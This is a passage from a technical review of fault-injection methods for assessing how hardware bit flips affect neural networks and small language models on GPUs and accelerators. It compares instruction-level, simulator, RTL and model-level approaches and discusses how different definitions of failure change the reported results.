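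Faults had different effects in different arithmetic units. In LeNet, 24.8% of faults in the integer unit ended in a DUE, compared with 4.0% in the floating-point unit. The special function unit, which computes functions such as exponentials, had the highest share of changed classifications, at 10.4%.

In *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025) also injected faults into tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one step, and predicate registers, which hold the yes-or-no conditions that decide whether an instruction takes effect. They tested more than 160,000 faults in ten complete networks and 240,000 in single layers, which took about 500 hours. Predicate faults mostly crashed the GPU. Faults in the integer multiply-add operation lowered accuracy by up to 80%, compared with up to 20%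 for faults in its floating-point equivalent or in the tensor cores.

The same study shows why an instruction-level result is specific to a particular combination of network, GPU and software. For the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, the desktop GPU ran an ordinary convolution kernel, while the Jetson ran one based on the Winograd method, which rearranges the arithmetic to save multiplications. A fault can therefore strike different instructions on the two devices, even though the weights are identical.

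An instruction-level tool can change only what software can see, such as registers, memory and the results of instructions. It cannot flip a bit inside the scheduler that picks the next warp, or in the pipeline registers that hold the state of unfinished instructions. The experimenter can imitate the effects of such a fault only if they already know what those effects are.

### Six small language models on an A100

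Chai and colleagues used a modified version of NVBitFI for the language-model campaign described earlier. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The models had 124 million to 3.2 billion weights.

With one flipped bit per run, an average of 21.7% of runs ended abnormally, in either an SDC or a DUE. With eight flipped bits, the average was 85.6%. This looks like a dramatic rise, but it is almost exactly what independent faults would produce. If each flip has a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal outcome, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

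1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.859

or 85.9%. The averages therefore give no sign that several faults make one another more dangerous.

DUEs made up a large share of outcomes even with one flip and became dominant as the number of flips grew, while the share of SDCs levelled off. Chai and colleagues suggest that crashes hide potential SDCs, because a run that crashes cannot produce a wrong answer. The plateau in SDCs is therefore not evidence that the models cope well with multiple faults.

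More than 90% of the DUEs had an identifiable cause. Most of these came from an address outside the permitted range, a misaligned address, or a register number that did not exist. GPT-2 more often produced invalid addresses, and the other two families more often produced invalid register numbers.

The researchers also traced 200 SDCs through the machine code. Numerical errors caused 89% of them and address errors the other 11%. In one numerical case, a single bit flip changed a reciprocal from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, the same change as in the earlier table for bit 30. In one address case, the GPU calculated the right number but stored it in the wrong place.

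Flips in bit 30 also caused by far the most SDCs, in up to 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. Flips in bits 0 to 12 caused SDCs in less than 1% of runs for every model. DUEs were spread much more evenly across bits. Flips in the low bits caused DUEs in about 17% of runs on average, and flips in bit 0 did so in 26.4%. Low bits matter a great deal when a register holds an address or a counter instead of a floating-point number. Protecting only the exponent bits would therefore prevent many SDCs but few DUEs.

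However, the campaign tested only every fourth bit from 0 to 28, plus bits 30 and 31, so it missed bit 14. When a 32-bit register holds two 16-bit numbers, bit 14 is the highest exponent bit of the lower number, and a flip there could be as harmful as one in bit 30.

The type of instruction mattered as well. Shifts, logical operations and address calculations were the most vulnerable, but they are rare in these models. Floating-point additions and tensor-core multiplications are common and were among the least vulnerable. Chai and colleagues used this to estimate a whole model's vulnerability from its mix of instructions:

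estimated vulnerability = sum over instruction types of (share of executed instructions × abnormal share for that type)

The estimate was usually too high, by up to 29.3% for the larger Qwen3 model and by less than 7% for GPT-2. The researchers attribute the error to dependencies between instructions, which the sum leaves out. The estimate still preserved the overall pattern of differences between the models, so it may be good enough for a rough comparison.

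To compare parts of the model, they counted how often a component's wrong output led to a wrong final answer. The final layer, which turns the model's internal values into a score for every possible token, was the most vulnerable. In the smaller Qwen3, more than 18% of its wrong outputs led to a wrong answer. The attention and feed-forward parts, which do most of the computation in each transformer block, came next at roughly 3 to 6%. Normalization layers, which rescale values to a standard range, were generally below 2%. The final layer's vulnerability fits the LLMFI finding that errors near the end do more harm, but the blocks followed that pattern less closely. In the larger Llama model, the first block was the most vulnerable, with an error rate close to 30%.

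The effect of model size was also inconsistent. The larger model in each family had a lower overall share of abnormal outcomes, but the components of the larger Llama were about 15% more vulnerable than those of the smaller one. There were only two sizes per family and none above 3.2 billion weights, so the results cannot support a prediction for models hundreds of times larger.

The experiments on instructions, bits, components, layers and tasks took about 1,750 GPU hours. Even so, the task comparison used single questions or passages instead of full test sets, because processing one passage from XSum, a summarization test, took trillions of instructions. The differences between tasks may therefore partly reflect the questions and passages chosen.

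### Simulating the chip's internal structure

A chip's microarchitecture is the way it carries out its instruction set, including its caches, register files, schedulers and the connections between them. A microarchitecture simulator models these parts at each clock cycle, so the experimenter can flip a bit in a cache even when no instruction is using it.

Sartzetakis, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2022) built such an injector, *gpuFI-4*, on GPGPU-Sim, an academic simulator of Nvidia GPUs. It can corrupt register files, shared memory (which a group of threads uses to exchange data), local memory, two kinds of first-level cache, and the second-level cache. For 12 general GPU programs, they ran 3,000 injections for every kernel and hardware structure.

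The simulator also reveals faults that change a program's timing but not its output. If a bit flip corrupts the tag that identifies a cache line's contents, the GPU may have to fetch the data again. On a simulated RTX 2060, up to 8.6% of the masked faults changed the number of clock cycles. Comparing outputs would not detect these faults, but they could matter in a system with a deadline.

A simulator is only as good as its model of the chip, and several simplifications affect the results:

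- **Caches:** GPGPU-Sim stores the labels of cache lines but not the data in them. gpuFI-4 therefore waits until the program reads the chosen line and then corrupts the data on its way to the program. The team could not make this work for instruction and constant caches.
- **Registers:** the simulator creates registers for each thread as needed instead of modelling one physical register file, so the team had to correct for unused registers, much as Hari and colleagues did.
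- **Error correction:** the simulated GPU has no ECC, although Nvidia's commercial chips do.
- **Instructions:** the most detailed mode works only with an instruction set much older than the simulated chips.

Sartzetakis and colleagues list support for GPU generations up to 2020. Simulators are likely to keep lagging behind new GPUs, because Nvidia and other vendors publish little about their chips' internal structure and academics have to infer the rest from documents and measurements.

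Speed is the other obstacle. Hari and colleagues measured 13 to 254 million warp instructions per second with SASSIFI, and cite at most 0.1 million for GPGPU-Sim running on a single processor thread. One trillion thread instructions, fewer than the XSum passage required, amount to about 31 billion warp instructions if every warp is full. At 0.1 million per second, one run would take more than three and a half days, and 3,000 runs would take about 30 years.

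### Register-transfer level and FPGA prototypes

An RTL description specifies every flip-flop in a chip and the logic between them. The experimenter chooses a flip-flop and a clock cycle, inverts the stored bit and simulates the rest of the computation. This method can inject faults into control logic and partial results as well as data, and the simulation shows how each fault spreads, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess. But the experimenter needs the design files, which are usually trade secrets. Many studies therefore use NVDLA, a neural network accelerator whose design Nvidia has published.

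Researchers can test every fault in a very small computation. *Thales* (2022) flipped every bit of every flip-flop in every cycle of a convolution on a 7-by-7 grid. This took 2.629 billion simulations and 216,000 CPU hours, or about 0.3 CPU seconds per simulation.

Realistic networks take far longer to simulate. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues report in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* that one RTL inference of a seven-layer network takes about 25 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 injections run one after another would take 174 days. A GPU is much larger than a simple accelerator, and Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues estimate that simulating 1,000 faults in an RTL model of a GPU running LeNet would take more than 10,000 days.

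Researchers have found several ways to reduce simulation time. One is to simulate different layers in parallel, like stations on an assembly line, which cut the time by more than 60%, according to the survey by Ruospo and colleagues. Another is to simulate only the part of the hardware that contains the fault and run everything else as ordinary software. A third is to use RTL simulation to build a catalogue of typical errors and then inject those errors in software, as Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) did in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*.

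Running an accelerator's design on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, is faster than simulating it. The engineer loads the design onto the FPGA together with extra circuits that can corrupt chosen signals, and the network then runs on real hardware. *Late Breaking Result* (2025) describes a prototype that processes 217 images per second with all of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The software injector used for comparison completed 5.8 runs per second for only two convolutional layers. The extra circuits took up a negligible part of the FPGA. The method still requires design files in a form that the FPGA tools can turn into circuits.

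FPGAs can also be the final product instead of a stand-in for another chip. The configuration memory is then an important target, because its bits define the circuits and one flip can rewire part of the accelerator. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues caution that such results vary between FPGAs and with temperature. Spreading a campaign over several boards to save time may therefore mix results that are not comparable.

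### How one fault spreads through a matrix multiplication

A single hardware fault can corrupt many of a layer's outputs, often in a regular pattern. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a small example shows why. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. In each case below, the fault flips the bit worth 4 in one number.

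| Fault | First row of product | Second row of product | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19, 22 | 43, 50 | Nothing |
| The finished total 19 becomes 23 | 23, 22 | 43, 50 | One entry |
| The 2 in A becomes 6 | 47, 54 | 43, 50 | A row |
| The 6 in B becomes 2 | 19, 18 | 43, 38 | A column |

Fetching numbers from memory takes time and energy, so processors fetch a number once and use it many times. If the fetched copy is wrong, every result that uses it can be wrong too, though some may still be correct. For example, if the 7 in B were 0, the faulty 6 in A would not affect the top left entry.

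The size of the pattern depends on where the corrupted copy is. To multiply large matrices, a GPU divides the result into rectangular blocks, and a group of threads computes each block from its own copies of the inputs. An error in one group's copy damages only the part of the row or column that lies inside that group's block. A fault in the control logic can corrupt the whole block, for example by changing the address of its input data or the number of products in each sum.

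### From flip-flops to error patterns

*FIdelity*, by He, Balaprakash and Li, uses this regularity in a fault-injection method for accelerators. An experimenter who knows how the hardware reuses each value can work out which outputs depend on a given flip-flop, then corrupt those outputs in software without simulating the circuit.

They call the maximum number of outputs that one flip can corrupt the reuse factor. In the simplest case, where each multiplier works on a new output in every cycle,

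reuse factor = number of multipliers that receive the value × number of cycles for which each uses it

The NVDLA configuration in their study has 16 parallel multiply-and-add units. All 16 receive the same input value and use it for one cycle, so a wrong input at this point corrupts 16 outputs. A weight goes to only one unit, but the unit keeps it for 16 cycles and applies it to 16 successive inputs, so a wrong weight can also corrupt 16 outputs. If the flip happens after the weight has been used for ten cycles, only the remaining six outputs are wrong. A running total contributes to a single output, so its reuse factor is 1.

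For a convolutional layer, the analysis gives the following patterns. A channel is the grid of outputs that one filter produces.

| Location and content of the flip-flop | Share of flip-flops | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the on-chip buffer, input | 2.5% | All that use the input |
| Before the on-chip buffer, weight | 4.8% | All in one channel |
| After the buffer, input | 16.2% | 16, at the same position in neighbouring channels |
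| After the buffer, weight | 21.6% | 1 to 16 neighbours in one row of a channel |
| Running total or finished output | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control, such as a signal that marks a result as ready | 5.7% | 1 |
| Global control, such as a layer's dimensions | 11.3% | Many or all |

A basic model-level tool flips bits in stored weights, inputs and outputs, which covers at most the first, second and fifth rows, or 45% of the flip-flops. Faults in another 38% produce groups of up to 16 wrong outputs, which no single bit flip in a stored tensor reproduces.

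For faults in data, FIdelity recalculates the affected outputs with the flipped value. For faults in local control, it replaces the affected output with a random number, because the circuit may pick up whatever value is on the wire. It counts every fault in active global control as a failure without simulating it. To justify this, He and colleagues note that when about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong, the network's final answer was right only about 15% of the time. The method also estimates how often each flip-flop is idle, since a fault in an idle one has no effect.

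To validate the method, the researchers injected 60,000 faults into the RTL design of NVDLA, 10,000 for each of six layers from image, language and activity-recognition networks. Of these, 9,956 produced wrong layer outputs and 72 made the system hang. They then compared each of the 10,028 cases with FIdelity's prediction:

- **Data:** in all 8,262 cases, FIdelity predicted exactly the right set of wrong outputs and exactly the right values.
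- **Local control:** in all 138 cases, it identified the one wrong output, but the values differed.
- **Global control:** about 9.5% of the injected faults did no harm in the end, so counting all of them as failures is somewhat pessimistic.

The validation is about as strong as it can be for data, but weaker for local control. He and colleagues expect random values to give similar results on average over a large enough sample, but 138 cases with the wrong values do not show this. In their 16-bit image classifiers, an error of more than 100 in a single output changed the final classification more than 45% of the time, compared with less than 4% for smaller errors. The failure fraction for local control will therefore be inaccurate if the random values are typically larger or smaller than the real ones.

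FIdelity ran more than 10,000 times as fast as RTL simulation, and 40 to 2,200 times as fast as a mixture of RTL and software. This speed allowed the researchers to inject 46 million faults into complete networks. They estimated that RTL simulation alone would have taken more than 100 million CPU hours to produce statistically meaningful results.

The method depends on the regular structure of accelerators, in which nearly every data flip-flop holds a number that also exists in the software. General-purpose processors lack this simple correspondence. The validation also covers only one type of accelerator. *ENFOR-SA* (2026) points out that nobody has validated FIdelity on systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass values from neighbour to neighbour, and injects faults into their RTL design instead. He and colleagues worked out the reuse factors for one such grid on paper but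 did not compare them with a simulation.

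## How the choice of level changes the result

Fast, model-level injection may be good enough to show which of two networks is more robust, or which protective measure works best, even when it gives the wrong failure fraction.

Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues rate the precision of software-level injection as low to medium and hardware simulation as medium to high, based on their own judgement. Measuring the difference means running the same workload at two or more levels and comparing the results.

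### Three ways to protect a network

In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) examined whether model-level and instruction-level injection would lead an engineer to choose the same protective measure. They tested three measures that restrict the range of a network's activations. Faults often produce huge numbers, so cutting off values outside the normal range removes many of the worst errors. Swap ReLU6 replaces the usual ReLU with a version whose output never exceeds 6, Ranger checks values at each convolutional block, and Adaptive Clipper adjusts the weights as well as the limits.

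The researchers tested LeNet5, trained on handwritten digits, and MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, both trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. At the model level, they flipped single bits in weights with a modified PyTorchFI. At the instruction level, they used an adapted NVBitFI to hold single bits at 0 or 1 in the registers and arithmetic units that one thread used on a desktop GPU, with 10,496 runs for register faults and 1,536 for faults in arithmetic units. The instruction-level campaigns took about 96 hours and the model-level ones about 3, but part of the difference comes from the hardware, because the model-level campaigns ran on a cluster with more powerful GPUs.

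In absolute terms, model-level faults caused critical SDCs in at most 10% of cases, compared with up to 31% for instruction-level faults. The gap was about threefold for the unprotected MobileNetV2 and twofold for LeNet5, but there was almost no gap for ResNet18. Model-level faults never caused a DUE, whereas register faults caused one in up to 47.5% of cases.

Part of this gap has little to do with the level. A stuck bit can corrupt every value that passes through it, while a single flip corrupts one weight. Esposito and colleagues therefore counted how often each stuck bit actually changed a value:

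bit error rate = (times the stuck bit changed a value) / (times the program used the register)

They then flipped many bits at once in the weights or activations, at rates in the same range. The table gives accuracy in percent for error rates between one in a million and one in 100,000. It has no rows for register faults, because register faults frequent enough to change values at these rates crashed the GPU.

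| Network and location of faults | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, activations | 75.12 | 93.96 | 88.10 | 93.55 |
| LeNet5, weights | 75.54 | 95.01 | 76.35 | 93.50 |
| LeNet5, arithmetic units | 86.20 | 91.63 | 90.51 | 91.42 |
| MobileNetV2, activations | 67.36 | 51.28 | 58.66 | 68.08 |
| MobileNetV2, weights | 66.56 | 72.45 | 81.63 | 69.37 |
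| MobileNetV2, arithmetic units | 34.32 | 49.11 | 60.63 | 68.47 |
| ResNet18, activations | 73.99 | 75.96 | 70.97 | 80.37 |
| ResNet18, weights | 30.66 | 41.26 | 30.64 | 43.92 |
| ResNet18, arithmetic units | 67.27 | 50.35 | 71.70 | 42.53 |

Esposito and colleagues conclude that moving to the instruction level completely changes the ranking of the measures. Their figures support this for ResNet18. Ranger gave the best accuracy when faults were in weights or activations, but the worst when they were in arithmetic units, where it was worse than no protection. For LeNet5, though, the four versions rank in the same order in every row. For MobileNetV2, Ranger was best against faults in activations and arithmetic units, but Swap ReLU6 was best against faults in weights. Weights and activations are both model-level targets, so for this network the choice between them mattered as much as the choice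 of level.

The study is also inconsistent about MobileNetV2. According to its results section, Adaptive Clipper prevented the most critical SDCs at the instruction level and Swap ReLU6 prevented the most at the model level, but the conclusion reverses the two. Two of the fault-free accuracies listed for MobileNetV2 in the instruction-level half of the table, 84.13% and 72.80%, match those of ResNet18 and differ from those in the model-level half. This looks like a copying error. Depending on which figure is right, faults in arithmetic units lower the accuracy of MobileNetV2 with Swap ReLU6 by either 12 or 22 points, compared with 13 with Ranger.

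The study is reasonable evidence that the level can change which measure looks best, but it is a poor guide to which measure to use. It also treats the instruction-level results as more realistic because they are closer to the hardware, without checking them against a lower level, a check that researchers have made for ordinary programs.

### Compiler instructions against machine instructions

In *Quantifying the Accuracy of High-Level Fault Injection Techniques for Hardware Faults*, Wei, Thomas and colleagues (2014) compared fault injection at two neighbouring levels. Their tool LLFI corrupts the results of LLVM IR instructions, while PINFI corrupts the results of the compiled machine instructions on an Intel processor. They ran six programs, including a file compressor and a ray tracer, and used each tool to inject 1,000 faults into each of five groups of instructions.

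For most programs, the SDC shares measured with LLFI and PINFI agreed within the sampling error. The crash shares differed by more, up to 17 percentage points over all instructions and up to 40 for arithmetic instructions. In the file compressor, 23% of the faults LLFI injected into arithmetic instructions caused a crash, compared with 63% of PINFI's.

Much of the difference comes from how memory addresses are calculated. LLVM IR has a special instruction for this, so LLFI does not count address calculations as arithmetic. The Intel processor often calculates addresses with ordinary additions and multiplications, and a wrong address is likely to crash the program. Sometimes the processor does the calculation inside the instruction that reads the memory, which leaves PINFI with no separate result to corrupt.

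The ranking of programs by crash share changed too. The ray tracer ranked second of the six with LLFI but fourth with PINFI. Wei and colleagues recommend compiler-level injection for studying SDCs but not crashes. Six years later, *Improving the Accuracy of IR-level Fault Injection* (Palazzi, Li and colleagues, 2020) still described the method's accuracy as unclear.

### Machine registers against gates

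Faults injected through machine instructions can reach only a small part of a processor. In 2013, Cho, Mirkhani and colleagues injected faults into the flip-flops of two processors and compared the outcomes with those of higher-level faults, in registers and program variables. *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison* (Schirmeier and Breddemann, 2019) reports that the higher-level results in that study were wrong by a factor of up to 45, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. One reason, according to Wei and colleagues, is that a single flip in the circuit can become several wrong bits by the time it reaches software. But Cho and colleagues argued that an inaccurate method is still useful if it leads engineers to the right design.

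Schirmeier and Breddemann tested that argument on the Arm Cortex-M0, a small processor for microcontrollers. They put up to 16 copies of its design on an FPGA and injected faults into its 20,956 gates, its 840 flip-flops and the registers visible to software. They ran 18 programs, with 20,000 injections for each program and method. Injections at the higher levels gave SDC shares from about half to 13.7 times those at gate level.

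The ranking of the programs nevertheless stayed roughly similar. It matched much better once the researchers compared estimated numbers of failures instead of percentages:

estimated failures = failure fraction × number of possible faults

The number of possible faults is the number of locations multiplied by the number of clock cycles, so it grows with the running time. One test program, a version of quicksort with built-in error detection, ran for 15.8 million cycles, while the unprotected version took 0.79 million. Because the protected version is exposed to faults for 20 times as many cycles, the protection helps only if the fraction of faults that cause a failure falls to less than a twentieth of the unprotected version's. After correcting for running time, almost every choice an engineer would have made from high-level results was also right at the gate level.

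This is the best evidence for fast methods, but it comes from one very simple processor, and the researchers injected faults only into the processor itself, not its memory.

### Processors with large caches

Results are less encouraging for larger chips. *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack* (Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, 2021) simulated four Arm processors running ten programs. For each program and processor, it injected 2,000 faults into each of five structures: the register file, the load/store queue and three caches. It compared the results with two faster methods, LLFI and a method that injects faults only into the registers, memory and instructions that the running software uses.

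The absolute values differed greatly. For sha, a program that computes a digital fingerprint of a file, 87.4% of LLFI's faults caused an SDC or a crash, compared with 2.3% in the full simulation. A large gap is normal because LLFI corrupts only values in use, while many bits in a real cache hold nothing the program will use again. More seriously, LLFI reversed the order of 14% of program pairs on one processor and 29% on another. The other fast method reversed 27 to 31%.

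Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos then protected two programs against SDCs with a technique that encodes data and duplicates instructions. The table shows the percentage of faults that caused an SDC or a crash before and after this protection, excluding faults the technique detected.

| Program | LLFI | Registers and memory in use | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sha | 87.4 → 26.3 | 73.0 → 19.2 | 2.3 → 3.0 |
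| smooth (image smoothing) | 48.6 → 22.4 | 62.5 → 18.4 | 3.1 → 3.4 |

Both fast methods suggest a large improvement, but the full simulation shows that the programs became slightly more vulnerable. The protected version of sha takes 2.1 times as long to run, which the researchers consider the main cause of the extra crashes. If faults arrive at a steady rate, a longer run also encounters more of them, so the protected program would fail about 2.7 times as often per run. Even corrected for running time, the LLFI result would contradict this, predicting about 37% fewer failures per run.

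Some faults are also invisible to any software-level tool. For example, if a bit flips in a cache holding a program's finished output, the output is wrong even though no instruction ever reads the wrong value. Such cases made up 29% on average, and up to 62%, of the faults that had an effect beyond the hardware. The technique also did not protect operating-system code, which accounted for 19.5% of sha's running time.

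The second-level cache dominates these totals because it is the largest structure. The protective technique might therefore look better on a chip with ECC in that cache.

Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, repeated the comparison for GPUs. They ran 11 general programs with NVBitFI on a real GPU and with gpuFI-4 on a simulated GPU of the same generation. The two methods ranked 23 of the 55 program pairs (42%) in opposite orders, compared with an expected 50% for random rankings. Sampling noise may explain some of the reversals, because the count includes pairs with nearly equal values. Restricting the simulated faults to the register file still left 42% of pairs reversed.

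In all 40 pairs of kernels where one kernel had a lower failure fraction in NVBitFI and also used less of the GPU's resources, that kernel was less vulnerable in the simulation too.

Yang and colleagues also tested triple redundancy, in which the GPU runs every thread three times and takes a majority vote. In the NVBitFI experiments, this effectively eliminated SDCs. In the simulation, some remained, and one kernel of an image-processing program had more than without the protection. Both methods showed that the protection made some kernels more vulnerable overall, but which ones depended on the method.

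The detailed experiments took 1,258 machine days, compared with 10 for NVBitFI. They were still simulations, and the simulated GPU had no ECC. These studies of ordinary programs also didn't test any modern deep networks. Networks may behave differently because they spend most of their time on a few regular operations, but the invisible faults in caches would affect them too.

### Which layers look most vulnerable

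Engineers often use fault injection to decide which layers of a network to protect, but there is less evidence on this question. In the LLMFI experiments, activation faults did the most harm in the final blocks of language models, while Chai and colleagues found that harm peaked in early layers of some models.

The two studies used different models and measured the harm differently, so their results don't show that the level of injection changes the ranking of layers. A controlled test would have to inject faults at both levels into the same model, with the same inputs and the same definition of failure.

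### Recording errors once and replaying them

Experimenters can combine the realism of a low level with the speed of a high one. They run a detailed campaign on a small part of the workload, record how the errors look, and then reproduce those errors in software. FIdelity does this by analysing how an accelerator reuses data. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, do it by experiment, with a tool called CLASSES. They applied it to YOLO V3, a network that finds and labels objects in images, in five steps:

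1. **Collect the operators.** The tool lists the basic operations in the network, such as convolution and addition, and saves real inputs for each. If the network uses an operation in several sizes, the tool keeps the smallest.
2. **Inject faults into each one.** A small test program runs a single operation on the GPU while SASSIFI flips bits in the registers of one thread. The researchers injected 360,000 faults into 11 operations and obtained 137,004 wrong outputs.
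3. **Classify the errors.** The tool compares each wrong output with the golden run and records how many values are wrong, by how much, and where they lie. A person inspects the cases that the script cannot classify.
4. **Store the patterns.** A database holds the patterns for each operation and how often each one occurs.
5. **Replay them.** TensorFlow runs the network up to a chosen operation, a short function applies one of the stored patterns to its output, and the rest of the network runs normally.

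The recorded patterns show what a campaign of single flips in activations would miss. The three convolutions differed sharply from a simple addition.

| Pattern of wrong values | Convolutions | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| One value | 41–51% | 90% |
| Several values in one row of a channel | 12–19% | 2% |
| The same position in several channels | 21–33% | 0% |
| Both of the last two combined | 12–16% | 0% |
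| No regular pattern | Under 2% | 8% |

Threads that compute a convolution share data, so an error in one can spread to others, while threads in an addition usually run independently. The wrong values rarely differed from the correct ones by a single bit. For most operations, the majority differed from the correct value by less than 1, and for additions, most of the wrong values were zero.

Bolchini and colleagues checked the method by comparing its effect on the final output with SASSIFI's. They called an output usable if it listed the same objects as the golden run, even if their positions had shifted. In 98.72% of cases, the two methods agreed on whether the output was usable.

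This figure doesn't show how well the patterns would work for new faults, another network or another GPU, because the researchers derived and tested the patterns on the same list of faults. It is also hard to judge without the share of usable outputs. If 95% of outputs were usable, a tool that labelled every output usable would already agree in 95% of cases.

Replaying the 137,004 errors took 15 hours, about a sixth of the 92 hours needed by a mixed set-up in which SASSIFI ran only the faulty operation and TensorFlow ran the rest. SASSIFI alone took about 15 minutes per run of the full network, so all 360,000 faults would have taken roughly ten years. The researchers also report that CLASSES was 44 to 63 times as fast as TensorFI, but TensorFI is another model-level tool, so that figure doesn't measure the gain over detailed injection.

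A replayed campaign contains only errors that reached an operation's output, so its failure fraction needs a correction:

P(failure | fault) = P(wrong output of the operation | fault) × P(failure | wrong output of the operation)

In the SASSIFI experiments, 38% of faults produced a wrong output, with rates ranging from 28% for division to 47% for one of the convolutions. If a tenth of the errors replayed by CLASSES made the final result unusable, about 3.8% of injected faults would do so. Crashes and hangs would add to that figure, because CLASSES does not replay them. It also leaves out faults in memories and caches, on the assumption that ECC corrects them.

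A simpler approach is to check a model-level tool against a detailed simulator and use it unchanged if the results agree. Huang and colleagues checked MRFI against Saca-FI, a fault injector built on a simulator of a systolic-array accelerator, by running VGG16 with 32-bit floating-point numbers in both. In both tools, flips in the high exponent bits caused most wrong classifications, and accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of flips grew. They attribute the remaining differences to the order in which the accelerator moves and processes data, since MRFI treats all values equally.

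The calibration includes no numerical measure of the agreement, and its result for exponent bits follows largely from the number format. It supports using MRFI to compare bit positions but provides little evidence about whether MRFI ranks layers or protective measures correctly.

Researchers combined levels before they applied the idea to neural networks. *Accurate microarchitecture-level fault modeling for studying hardware faults* introduced SWAT-Sim, which uses hierarchical simulation to ease the trade-off between speed and accuracy. *High-fidelity error injection and acceleration techniques*, a 2020 dissertation, combines injectors at several levels with new sampling methods.

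### Matching the level to the question

Safety engineering sets the strictest requirements. In *Fault-Effect Analysis on Multiple Abstraction Levels in Hardware Modeling*, Tabacaru, Chaari and colleagues describe RTL and gate-level injection as the de facto standard for verifying a chip's safety by simulation under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. In *Safety-Verification Flow Sporting Gate-Level Accuracy and Near Virtual-Prototype Speed*, the same team at the chip maker Infineon warns that faults in faster transaction-level models, which simulate whole data transfers instead of individual signals, correlate poorly with gate-level faults. Engineers who use these models may waste effort building protection against faults that cannot occur.

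The table lists the least detailed injection level that the evidence supports for each of several common questions. A recent GPU may have no suitable simulator, in which case instruction-level injection is the most detailed option available to anyone outside the manufacturer.

| Question | Least detailed level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which number format or bit position is riskiest, early in a design? | Model level | Huang and colleagues found the same trend for bit positions in a detailed simulator. Small differences should count as ties. |
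| Which layers need protection? | Model level for a shortlist, then error patterns recorded on the target hardware | Bolchini and colleagues found that faults in convolutions often corrupt many values. A controlled comparison of layer rankings is still missing. |
| Which software protection works best? | Microarchitecture | Esposito and colleagues found a reversal between the model and instruction levels, and Yang and colleagues found more below the instruction level. |
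| How often do faults in registers and arithmetic crash the program? | Machine instructions | Wei and colleagues found compiler-level errors of up to 40 percentage points. |
| How often do faults anywhere in the chip's memories crash the program? | Microarchitecture | Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos found that software-level methods often misjudge whether crashes or SDCs dominate. |
| Is the chip safe enough for a formal safety case? | RTL or gate level | Tabacaru and colleagues describe this as the de facto standard for simulation. |

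## Choosing inputs, a definition of failure and a rate to report

Two groups can inject the same faults at the same level and still report failure fractions that differ tenfold, because they count different outputs as wrong. The result also depends on which inputs they choose and what they divide the number of failures by.

### Which outputs count as failures

Suppose a language model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. An experimenter repeats the test with one fault per question. The text changes in 120 answers, but the final answer changes in only 30. Of these 30, 18 go from right to wrong, six from wrong to right, and six from one wrong answer to another. These invented results support four different figures:

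| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any token changed | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| Final answer changed | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Correct answer lost | 18 / 800 | 2.25% |
| Drop in accuracy | (18 − 6) / 1,000 | 1.2 points |

An engineer checking whether a processor works needs the strictest definition, because a healthy processor would reproduce the text exactly. Someone who wants to know how often users get a worse answer would count the correct answers that became wrong. The drop in accuracy is the most lenient measure here, because faults that happen to correct wrong answers offset some of those losses.

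For image classifiers, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, defined four kinds of SDC:

- SDC-1: the top class differs from the golden run's top class.
- SDC-5: the top class is not among the golden run's top five.
- SDC-10% and SDC-20%: the confidence in the top class changes by more than 10% or 20%.

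They simulated faults in an accelerator running four classifiers. For the three trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the definitions gave nearly the same results. For ConvNet, which has ten classes, SDC-5 was rare and changes in confidence were common. The number of classes explains much of this. If a fault replaced the right label with a random wrong one, the new label would be in the golden run's top five in four cases out of nine for ConvNet, but in four out of 999 for the ImageNet classifiers.

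In AlexNet with 16-bit numbers, only 5.5% of the faults that reached the last layer changed the ranking of the classes. A campaign that counted any difference in that layer as a failure would therefore report about 18 times as many failures as one that counted only changes in the ranking.

Papers also use the same label for different definitions of failure. *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) calls a fault unsafe if it changes the top class or moves its confidence by more than 5%. Its charts label these faults SDC-1, although Li and colleagues' SDC-1 ignores confidence. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues found about 50% more unsafe faults in LeNet's convolutional layers than in its fully connected layers, the opposite of the earlier result. They attribute the reversal to the type of fault, since they studied permanent faults and Li and colleagues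 studied soft errors. But the two studies also differed in their definitions of failure, networks and the hardware they represented, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the reversal.

### Missed objects and wrong text

An object detector lists the objects in an image, with a label and a box for each. Ruospo and colleagues count a fault in a detector as unsafe if the number of objects changes, a label changes, or the box of the top-ranked object moves by more than 5%. Bolchini and colleagues, in the YOLO experiments described earlier, accepted shifted boxes as long as the list of objects stayed the same. A fault that only moved the top-ranked object's box by 10% would therefore count as a failure in the first study but not in the second.

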